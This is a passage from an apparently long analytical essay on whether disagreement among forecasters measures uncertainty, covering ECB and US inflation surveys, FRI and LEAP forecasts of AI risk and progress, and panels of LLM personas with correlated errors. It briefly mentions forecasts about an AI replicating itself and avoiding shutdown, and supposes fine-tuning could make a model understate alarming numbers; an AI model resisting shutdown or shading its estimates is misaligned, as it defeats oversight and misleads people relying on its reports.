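The most recent of these studies, Vansteenberghe's *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), suggests that how well disagreement tracks uncertainty can depend on the state of the economy. He used ECB surveys from 1999 to mid-2026 and split the variance of the pooled density into the average individual variance and the dispersion of the forecasters' means. For each part, he fitted one straight line for rounds in which the average inflation forecast was below the 2% target and another for rounds in which it was above.

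When expected inflation is at the target, disagreement is 0.038 and average individual variance is 0.383, both in squared percentage points. For each percentage point that expected inflation falls below the target, disagreement rises by 0.113 and individual variance by 0.004, which is not statistically different from zero. For each percentage point above the target, disagreement rises by 1.028 and individual variance by 0.855. The table gives the resulting values as standard deviations, in percentage points.

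| Expected inflation | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | Individual share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 91% |
| 3% | 1.11 | 1.03 | 54% |

When expected inflation in the euro area drops from 2% to 1%, disagreement among forecasters doubles, but individual uncertainty stays the same. When expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, both increase, but disagreement becomes about five times as large while individual uncertainty doesn't quite double. At the 2% target, where the euro area has spent much of its history, disagreement is less than a third of individual uncertainty.

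The lines above the target rely heavily on data from 2022 and 2023. In those years, forecasters put so much probability in the survey's highest range, which has no upper limit, that Vansteenberghe treats the measured variances as order-of-magnitude estimates. The flat line below the target averages two different periods. As expected inflation fell further below the target, individual uncertainty rose slightly in 1999–2016 but fell in 2017–2026. The pattern may not extend beyond inflation, since uncertainty about growth rises on both sides of growth's long-run trend.

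### What should disagreement be compared with?

All these studies use stated densities as the measure of true uncertainty, which assumes that forecasters know how uncertain they should be. Rich and colleagues tested this assumption against the ECB forecasters' later errors. Stated uncertainty explained essentially none of the variation in the size of one-year-ahead errors for either inflation or growth.

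This could mean that the densities are poor, and there is other evidence that they are too narrow. But errors are also a noisy measure of uncertainty. A forecaster who correctly states a standard deviation of 1 point will have an error below 0.5 points about 38% of the time. If the correct figure is 2 points, errors that small will occur about 20% of the time. One outcome per quarter is therefore weak evidence of whether uncertainty was high in that quarter. In the ECB data, errors varied almost seven times as much as stated uncertainty for inflation, and more than ten times as much for growth.

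The answer ranges in a questionnaire can also affect stated uncertainty. In early 2014 the Philadelphia Fed changed the ranges for its inflation question, lowering the start of the highest range from 8% to 4%. Li and Tay (2021), in *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion*, noticed that forecasters' densities were narrower on average from that survey onwards. They suspect a framing effect, which would be similar to prompt sensitivity in LLMs.

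Li and Tay found that disagreement between US forecasters' probability distributions from 1992 to 2016 was related to an index of macroeconomic uncertainty, which measures how hard the economy is to predict at a given time. The relation was strongest at longer horizons. Disagreement was not related to the uncertainty that forecasters stated, and stated uncertainty showed little relation to the index. Some of the negative findings may therefore reflect flaws in the forecasters' distributions, as well as in disagreement, as measures of uncertainty.

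*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) compared the accuracy of individual ECB forecasters between 1999 and 2014. Within a given survey, forecasters who disagreed more with the others were less accurate, and this disagreement predicted accuracy better than stated uncertainty did. Some of this is arithmetic, because when the average forecast turns out to be nearly right, a forecaster's distance from it nearly equals that forecaster's error. The finding helps in deciding whose forecast to trust, but not much in deciding which survey's average forecast to trust, and most of the variation in accuracy was between surveys.

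Every study has to choose how to spread a forecaster's probability within each range of the questionnaire. According to Clements and colleagues, the economist Alexander Glas found that variance estimates hardly depend on whether one puts all the probability at the midpoint or spreads it evenly. The choice between variances and interquartile ranges matters more. For ECB inflation forecasts one year ahead, it changes the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty from 0.46 to 0.17.

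### Forecast horizon

In both surveys, disagreement tracks uncertainty better at short horizons for inflation but at long horizons for growth, whereas the decomposition in the previous section implies that it should do better at short horizons for both. In the Bank of England survey, the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty falls from 0.77 at one year to 0.62 at three years for inflation, but rises from 0.54 to 0.81 for growth. The correlations move in the same directions in the ECB's full sample.

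Studies that mix forecast horizons can exaggerate how well disagreement tracks uncertainty. The US survey asks about calendar years, so its density forecasts for 2027 cover a shrinking period as 2027 passes. Both disagreement and stated uncertainty tend to fall as the end of the year approaches. Pooling the four quarterly surveys would therefore produce a positive correlation even if the two were unrelated at any fixed horizon. That correlation would fail the added-value test, because forecasts for next month are already known to be more certain than forecasts for next year.

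### Who answers the survey

Disagreement can also change because different people answer the survey. Some forecasters are habitually optimistic or pessimistic, and Boero and colleagues found that in the Bank of England's panel this tendency was almost unrelated to how uncertain they were. If a habitual pessimist skips a survey, disagreement may fall even though neither the outlook nor anyone's confidence has changed.

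One respondent can have a large effect on disagreement as measured by the standard deviation. In the second quarter of 2003, a member of the ECB's panel forecast inflation of −1.0% for the second year ahead, while everyone else forecast between 1.25% and 2.5%. If there were 49 other forecasts, with an average of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, adding this one would raise the standard deviation to 0.46 but barely affect the interquartile range.

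The same forecast also distorted Rich and colleagues' variance-based measure of uncertainty. They calculated it by subtracting disagreement from the variance of the pooled density, so a jump in disagreement made uncertainty appear to drop. They left this observation out because the calculation itself would have created a negative relationship between the two.

Changes in the panel don't seem to explain the weak ECB results as a whole. The results changed little when the same researchers and Joshua Abel repeated the analysis with various groups of regular respondents for a 2016 article. Smaller panels are more vulnerable to such changes.

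### Herding and strategic forecasts

Forecasters may also report something other than their best guess. They have a reason to stay close to the consensus, which economists call herding, if their employers would forgive a mistake that everybody made. Those who want publicity have a reason to stand out, because being right attracts more attention when few others are.

A simple model shows what this does to disagreement. Let $m_j$ be forecaster $j$'s honest forecast and $\bar m$ the average of the honest forecasts. The forecaster reports

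$$p_j=(1-h)\,m_j+h\,\bar m,$$

where $h$ is the strength of herding. The standard deviation of the reports is then $1-h$ times that of the honest forecasts. If $h$ is 0.5, disagreement is half what it should be. If forecasters exaggerate their differences, so that $h$ is −0.5, it is one and a half times what it should be. What they privately believe, including how uncertain they are, is the same in both cases.

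If forecasters always herded equally strongly, disagreement would misstate the amount of uncertainty but would still rank the surveys correctly from least to most uncertain. The ranking would be less accurate if herding varied with the outlook. For example, forecasters might stay closest to the consensus when they feel least sure of their own judgement, and disagreement could then fall as uncertainty rose.

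The US and ECB surveys identify individual answers only by number, and Clements and colleagues suggest that this anonymity may discourage strategic reporting. Anonymity is less of a safeguard against strategic reporting if a firm sends the survey the forecast it has already published under its own name.

### How to use these surveys carefully

Where density forecasts exist, a careful user measures uncertainty from them and reports disagreement separately, as one component of the pooled variance. Boero and colleagues point out that survey reports often show the spread of the point forecasts but say little about uncertainty, even when they publish the average density. When the average density is available, readers can estimate average individual variance by subtracting disagreement from the pooled variance, as Rich and colleagues did. They should first check for outliers, as the ECB example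 from 2003 shows.

Boero and colleagues also recommend comparing two surveys using only the people who answered both. Checking whether the questionnaire's ranges were wide enough helps too. The ECB's ranges for growth were too limited in early 2009, so the densities looked misleadingly narrow just as disagreement spiked. Rich and colleagues excluded that survey from their one-year-ahead growth results too.

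When a survey collects only point forecasts, a large jump in disagreement is worth investigating, but a small change or a return to normal is weak evidence about uncertainty. The part of uncertainty that disagreement doesn't capture has to be estimated separately, usually from the past errors of the average forecast. That requires a long record of outcomes and assumes that future shocks will be about as large as past ones.

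## What does disagreement among human forecasters say about AI risk?

Human forecasters disagree far more about AI risk than economists do about inflation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent ruin of humanity's future) at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. Those two views are extremes. Tournaments and expert panels give a better idea of how wide the disagreement is, because they put one precisely worded question to many people.

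### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other threats. Others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on short-run geopolitical questions. These were their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
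|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

As the forecast horizon lengthens, the groups' disagreement grows when measured in percentage points but shrinks when measured as the ratio between their forecasts.

Individuals differed much more than the groups did. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest probability was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers ranging from one in a thousand to near certainty. Participants had incentives to persuade each other, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that their beliefs hardly converged.

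Some of the spread in such tiny probabilities may come from how people handle small numbers. The tournament's organisers also asked members of the public how likely extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they gave odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. People's answers can therefore depend on how a question is put, much as an LLM's answers depend on its prompt, at least when people have little experience with the quantity.

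The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed several hundred experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Its newest forecasts of catastrophe, made in May and June 2026, appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters thus gave this outcome a higher probability than experts did, although they had been less worried than experts about extinction in 2022.

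### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

LEAP collects ranges as well as best guesses for many of its questions, so its researchers can separate disagreement from individual uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) fitted a distribution to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and pooled the results. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. The split varied little between questions. Disagreement's share was 47% for driverless taxi trips in 2030, for example, and 52% for the share of new drug sales in 2040 from drugs discovered with AI.

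Disagreement made up only about 6% of the pooled variance in the ECB figures given earlier for longer-term inflation. Someone who has only point forecasts therefore misses much less of the uncertainty on AI questions than on inflation. If disagreement is 51% of the variance, its standard deviation is 71% of the pooled standard deviation.

This applies to measurable quantities such as taxi trips and drug sales. When experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, each gives one number, so there is no range to compare the dispersion with. When experts do give ranges, these may be too narrow, as economists' often are, and pooling them can't correct that.

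### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about consequences

A forecast of AI risk depends on how capable the forecaster thinks AI will become and what they think would happen then. Researchers can separate these two judgments by asking for forecasts that assume a given level of capability.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts of epidemic risk from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material was mandatory.

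Suppose that two experts accept both 0.3% without the capabilities and 1.5% with them. One thinks the capabilities have a 10% chance of arriving in time and the other 90%. Their overall forecasts are

$$0.1\times1.5\%+0.9\times0.3\%=0.42\%,\qquad 0.9\times1.5\%+0.1\times0.3\%=1.38\%.$$

Testing the models would remove this disagreement. The researchers ran the virology test and found that existing models had already passed the threshold. But no test of a model can show whether 1.5% is the right figure once the capabilities exist. Experts could disagree about that for decades, because a risk of 1.5% a year would produce an epidemic only about once every 67 years.

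Forecasters seem to disagree more about the consequences of AI progress than about its speed. In LEAP's 2026 risk survey, the median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That fivefold difference is small next to the range of individual answers in the 2022 tournament. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) broke down the variance in experts' economic forecasts and also found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

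### Two groups who tried to find their cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

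The two sides mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The two sides shared one strong crux, which was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. But participants' answers implied that resolving one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

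Simple probability explains why a gap of this size is hard to close. If $c$ is some piece of evidence, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

$$P(\text{catastrophe})\;\ge\;P(c)\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid c).$$

A sceptic at 0.12% who would move to 20% on seeing $c$ must therefore give $c$ a probability of at most 0.6%. More generally, sceptics don't expect to see any evidence strong enough to convert them.

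Much of the gap lay in expectations about the long run. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These figures are close partly because the set included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

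### Evidence or worldview?

FRI traced part of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This may be a lasting difference in how the two groups reason, or it may arise only because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory.

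People with different starting points can read the same evidence in opposite ways. One LEAP expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress by 2030, while another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense". METR (2025), which worked with FRI on a pilot survey about AI that automates AI research, also started from the problem that experts disagree about what the available measurements imply.

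A difference in worldview counts as uncertainty for a reader who can't tell which worldview is right, even if every forecaster is confident. But like the lasting gap between optimistic and pessimistic economists, it doesn't show when uncertainty has risen. It also affects many questions at once, so it does little to identify the estimates that most need checking.

Forecasters' opinions changed slightly over nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale of technologies. The experts' average forecast had risen by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of these participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

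Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research, rather than from differences in evidence or worldview. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* found that the experts least familiar with this research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading it might change their minds, but people who are already worried are also more likely to take up the subject, so the correlation doesn't show that ignorance causes low estimates.

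### When AI questions resolved

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked yet, but some forecasts of AI progress have resolved. In several prominent cases, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains reading comprehension questions about long texts. The last two columns show the gap between the groups.

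| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 6.3 | 1.39 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.1 | 0.98 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 17.8 | 1.46 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 23.4 | 1.12 |

The two groups' forecasts were closest in percentage points on the Olympiad, the outcome both considered least likely. In log-odds, which don't compress differences between small probabilities, the gap between the groups has no clear relation to how surprising the result was. Four questions are a very small sample, and all four depended on the general pace of AI progress.

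In an earlier set of forecasts, individual uncertainty didn't give enough warning either. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked full probability distributions that forecasters gave for AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the result fell far into the upper tail of their distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, and machine learning researchers had improved by the second year.

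LEAP provides a more recent and more dramatic case. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved.

| By the end of | Median | Middle half of experts | Width in points | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
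| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 17 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40 | 2.2 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 51 | 2.3 |

A year later it had happened twice. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

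Nine in ten of the experts had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 44.5% or less. Measured in percentage points, their forecasts were closest together for 2027, the date for which their median was furthest from what happened. Measured in log-odds, the spread was about the same for all three dates, so neither measure indicated that the 2027 forecast was less reliable than the others.

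Many of the experts who gave low forecasts cited the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. They thought this made a positive answer by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. They may have misjudged AI even if they were right about the rules.

Two other LEAP questions went the same way:

- **Programming.** In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, so one problem more or less changes the score by almost seven points.
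- **Length of tasks.** In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a software task, measured in the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey had even closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The biorisk study had a similar result, since its median respondent had expected models to pass the virology threshold only after 2030.

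In Lahiri and Sheng's decomposition, these were largely common errors. The three LEAP groups' medians for task length were within half an hour of each other, and all three were nearly out of date within weeks. Forecasters can also make the opposite common error and be too optimistic about technology, as participants in the 2022 tournament were about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

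The spread of forecasts was still useful. The top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030, and a quarter of experts gave a Millennium Prize result by 2030 at least an even chance. Someone who planned for these high forecasts as well as the median would have been better prepared. The spread showed that some informed people took fast progress seriously, but it didn't show that the median was too low.

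These cases can't replace a proper ranking test, because surprises attract attention and a fair test would also include the questions where nothing unexpected happened. The short-run record can't settle the dispute about catastrophe either, because in the 2022 tournament FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-run risks.

### Can human dispersion be the yardstick for a persona panel?

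For latent quantities, a human panel is the best available reference for the spread of a persona panel's forecasts. Its members have different training, sources and experience, and some of their errors are independent. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, which could happen only if some individual errors cancelled out. If informed people's forecasts range from 0.1% to 20% and the personas' range from 2% to 4%, the personas are leaving out positions that informed people have reasons to hold.

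But a panel of LLM personas that matched human dispersion exactly would also reproduce the faults in human forecasts. On the Millennium Prize question, personas that reproduced the experts' forecasts for 2027 would have had the same narrow range around the same low median.

The spread of human forecasts also depends on whom the organisers invite. Suppose that everyone in the adversarial collaboration had given their own group's median. With 11 people on each side, the average forecast is 10.1% and the standard deviation is 9.9 points. With two concerned participants and 20 sceptics, the average is 1.9% and the standard deviation is 5.7 points, although both panels contain the same two opinions. A researcher could therefore match or miss a human benchmark just by choosing a different panel.

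The source of disagreement matters as well as its size. Murphy and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely, but mostly within professions; differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely significant. A persona panel whose simulated economist and simulated engineer always differ could have the same standard deviation as a human panel without reproducing this pattern. LEAP's questions are broad, so profession may matter more for a specialised quantity such as the success rate of a cyberattack.

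The spread of human forecasts is therefore a reasonable check on whether a persona panel covers the range of informed opinion, provided that both panels answer the same question in the same format with the same evidence. It can't show how large the persona panel's errors will be. Measuring those errors requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and outcomes on AI progress have repeatedly been far from the middle of the human forecasts.

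## What changes when all the forecasters are one language model?

Members of a human panel make some of their mistakes independently, but a single trained model produces every answer in a persona panel. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), such a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users normally talk to. If this is right, the simulated malware analyst and compliance officer draw on the same learned material, so a mistake in it can affect both.

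### What the dispersion of a persona panel contains

Let $y$ be the true value and write the forecast of persona $j$ as

$$p_j=y+g+b+r_j+e_j.$$

Here $g$ is the error that all current language models share, $b$ is the base model's own error, $r_j$ is the effect of the persona and $e_j$ is sampling noise. If playing a role shifts every persona's answer in the same direction, that shift counts as part of $b$.

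The panel mean misses the truth by $g+b+\bar r+\bar e$. But when we subtract the panel mean from one of the forecasts, most of this drops out:

$$p_j-\bar p=(r_j-\bar r)+(e_j-\bar e).$$

The truth cancels out of the dispersion, as do $g$ and $b$, which together make up the common error. The dispersion therefore depends only on persona effects and sampling noise, however wrong the base model is.

Lahiri and Sheng's decomposition for human forecasters works the same way, but personas of one language model share more of their error. If forty economists use forty different models of the economy, the faults in those models differ and add to the disagreement. But five personas may all rely on the same faulty picture of cybercrime, and that shared fault is part of $b$ and adds nothing to their disagreement.

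Using several base models would bring their individual errors back into the dispersion, but $g$ would still cancel. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used six language models to simulate answers to opinion surveys in 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Zerhoudi then estimated part of this common error from the real survey results of seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points but left disagreement between the models unchanged, because it shifted every model's answer to a given question by the same amount.

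Error common to all the forecasters matters less when they are estimating a difference. If a model puts the success rate of an attack 10 points too high both with and without AI help, its estimate of how many points AI adds is still correct. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the common error was constant across countries and so cancelled in comparisons between them. But a model that misjudges what AI can do will make a larger error in the scenario with AI help than in the one without, and subtraction won't remove the extra error.

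### Five personas with correlated errors

To see how large the gap between dispersion and error can be, suppose that each persona's error averages zero over many questions, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points, and that any two personas' errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. The variance of each persona's error is then 100, of which $\rho\sigma^2=90$ is shared by all personas and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2=10$ is specific to that persona.

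The expected variance of the panel, computed by dividing by $J-1$, is the persona's own part:

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]=(1-\rho)\sigma^2=10,$$

which corresponds to a dispersion of about 3.2 points. Averaging five personas reduces their own errors but not the common one, so the mean squared error of the panel mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)=100\left(0.9+\frac{0.1}{5}\right)=92,$$

and the typical error is about 9.6 points, three times the dispersion. These are the values for other correlations:

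| Correlation | Dispersion | Error of the mean, 5 personas | Error of the mean, 100 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, going from five personas to a hundred reduces the error of the mean by only a tenth of a point. Dispersion doesn't rise toward that error either, because a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the same 3.2 points. The table also shows that as correlation rises, dispersion falls and the error of the mean grows.

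Another way to put this is to ask how many independent forecasters the panel is worth. An average of $n$ independent forecasts has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five personas with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.09 independent forecasters, and adding more personas can never raise that number above $1/\rho=1.11$. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine different language models acting as judges. Their average correlation is 0.39, so a panel of such judges, however large, is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

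Dispersion may still be useful. If $\rho$ is 0.9 on every question and only $\sigma$ varies, the error of the mean is always three times the dispersion. The panel would then pass the ranking test, and multiplying its dispersion by three would give the right amount of uncertainty. If persona effects are instead about equally large on every question, while the base model's error is small on some and huge on others, dispersion doesn't indicate which questions have large errors. The usefulness of dispersion therefore depends heavily on whether personas differ more on the questions that the base model gets wrong, which can't be determined from the algebra.

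### Where the common error comes from

All the personas rely on the same training data. If public reports of cyberattacks rarely mention that the attacker used AI, a model trained on those reports will have few examples of AI-assisted attacks to draw on, whether it answers as a network defender or as an intelligence analyst. A human intelligence analyst might know of cases that never became public.

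The roles also share a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) lists approximate cutoffs for 15 models, including September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and August 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every role lacks information about later events unless the prompt describes them.

AI progress since early 2025 is a good example of what this can do. METR reports the length of task that AI completes half the time, as well as the 80% length mentioned earlier. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour, and METR had found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026 METR was reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

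Suppose a model whose training data end in March 2025 is asked to forecast the time horizon 20 months later. Five personas, ranging from a sceptic to an enthusiast, assume doubling times of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 months. Starting from one hour, they forecast 4.7, 5.7, 7.2, 10 and 16 hours. The highest forecast is more than three times the lowest, but all five are far below 27 hours. If the old trend had continued, the same five forecasts, with the same spread, would have been centred on the right answer.

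The model in this example could have done better, since METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, based on only six data points. But how much weight to give such limited evidence is a judgement, and every persona's judgement comes from the same base model.

Researchers can reduce this problem by putting recent evidence in the prompt. But every persona then sees the same evidence, so they all share any omissions or errors the researchers made.

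Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, is a third possible source. It may give the model habits that persist across personas. For example, if fine-tuning has made the model reluctant to state alarming numbers, every persona may give lower answers, including the alarmist. A change of persona might also suspend such a habit, so researchers have to check each model to see whether a particular habit persists.

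### A persona is an instruction

Human forecasters already have their own outlooks when they take a survey, but a persona's outlook is written by the researcher. If a prompt tells a model that it is risk-averse and its answer then shifts, this shows that the model follows instructions, which we already knew.

We can represent this by giving each persona a stance $s_j$ between −1 (very cautious) and 1 (very bold), and letting the model shift its answer by $a$ points per unit of stance, so that $r_j=a\,s_j$. Ignoring sampling noise, the dispersion is then

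$$D=|a|\times\text{standard deviation of the stances}.$$

Suppose the model would answer 30% without a persona and $a$ is 10 points. Stances of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 then give forecasts from 20% to 40%, with a dispersion of 7.1 points. If the researcher rewords the personas so that every stance is halved, for instance by changing "very cautious" to "somewhat cautious", dispersion falls to 3.5 points even though the evidence about attackers is the same.

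Even the direction of the shift can be unclear. Murray and colleagues' network defender persona, for example, gives "conservative estimates." In ordinary English a conservative estimate is a low one, but in safety engineering it often means assuming the worst, so the same phrase could lead one base model to lower its forecast and another to raise it.

Such instructions could produce meaningful dispersion in one case. Suppose the model has something like a density forecast, and a cautious persona reports its 25th percentile while a bold one reports its 75th. The distance between them is then the interquartile range of the model's forecast, which is wide when the forecast is uncertain and narrow when it isn't. This resembles dispersion among human forecasters with different loss functions. For this to work, the persona effect $a$ must grow with the model's uncertainty, and a researcher who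 believes it does could ask the model for the two percentiles directly. Either way, the result would include only the uncertainty represented in the model's forecast. A forecast that misses an acceleration may also have a narrow range around the old trend.

### Can roles bring out different knowledge?

Defenders of persona panels can reasonably reply that the personas may differ because they draw on different parts of the model's training data. A language model is trained on security bulletins, court records, malware analyses and insurance reports, and a single answer can't use all of that material. Asking the model to answer as a malware analyst may produce an answer that covers how attackers evade detection, while asking it to answer as a compliance officer may produce one that covers backups and reporting rules.

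Some experiments suggest that personas with distinct methods make errors on somewhat different items. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, gave 31 personas to each of three language models and asked which of two stories was more similar to a third. Some personas had an analytical framework, such as a postcolonial critic, and others were everyday characters, such as a taxi driver. The personas with frameworks were slightly less accurate individually (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46) and their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). The difference in correlation is more relevant than the difference in vote accuracy, which amounts to only one or two of the 200 items in the development set.

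*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) combined verdicts from 12 different prompts to one model and, as a control, from the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts, so the benefit didn't come only from averaging out sampling noise. However, these prompts told the model to check different aspects of a proof, which is more like dividing up the work than assigning personas.

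Other experiments have found that expert roles can make a model's answers worse. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 71.6% without a persona and at most 68.0% with one, though expert roles improved performance on other tasks, including writing and extracting information. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. The prompt without a role did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology. A role may therefore change how an answer sounds without adding knowledge, or may even keep the model from using knowledge it has.

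The reply works only if the model has relevant knowledge that it doesn't use by default, and the role brings out that knowledge instead of just a stereotype of how such a person talks. That would be enough to improve the panel's average. For the spread of its forecasts to signal uncertainty, the differences in knowledge must also be larger on questions where the panel mean is further from the truth. That could happen where the evidence is mixed and people in each profession know a different part of it, but not where the decisive fact is missing from both the training data and the prompt, because no role can bring it out.

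Douven distinguishes a wide spread of estimates from diverse errors, meaning errors that are only weakly correlated. Crowds benefit from diverse errors, which a wide spread of estimates doesn't guarantee.

### Why dispersion can improve an average without measuring its error

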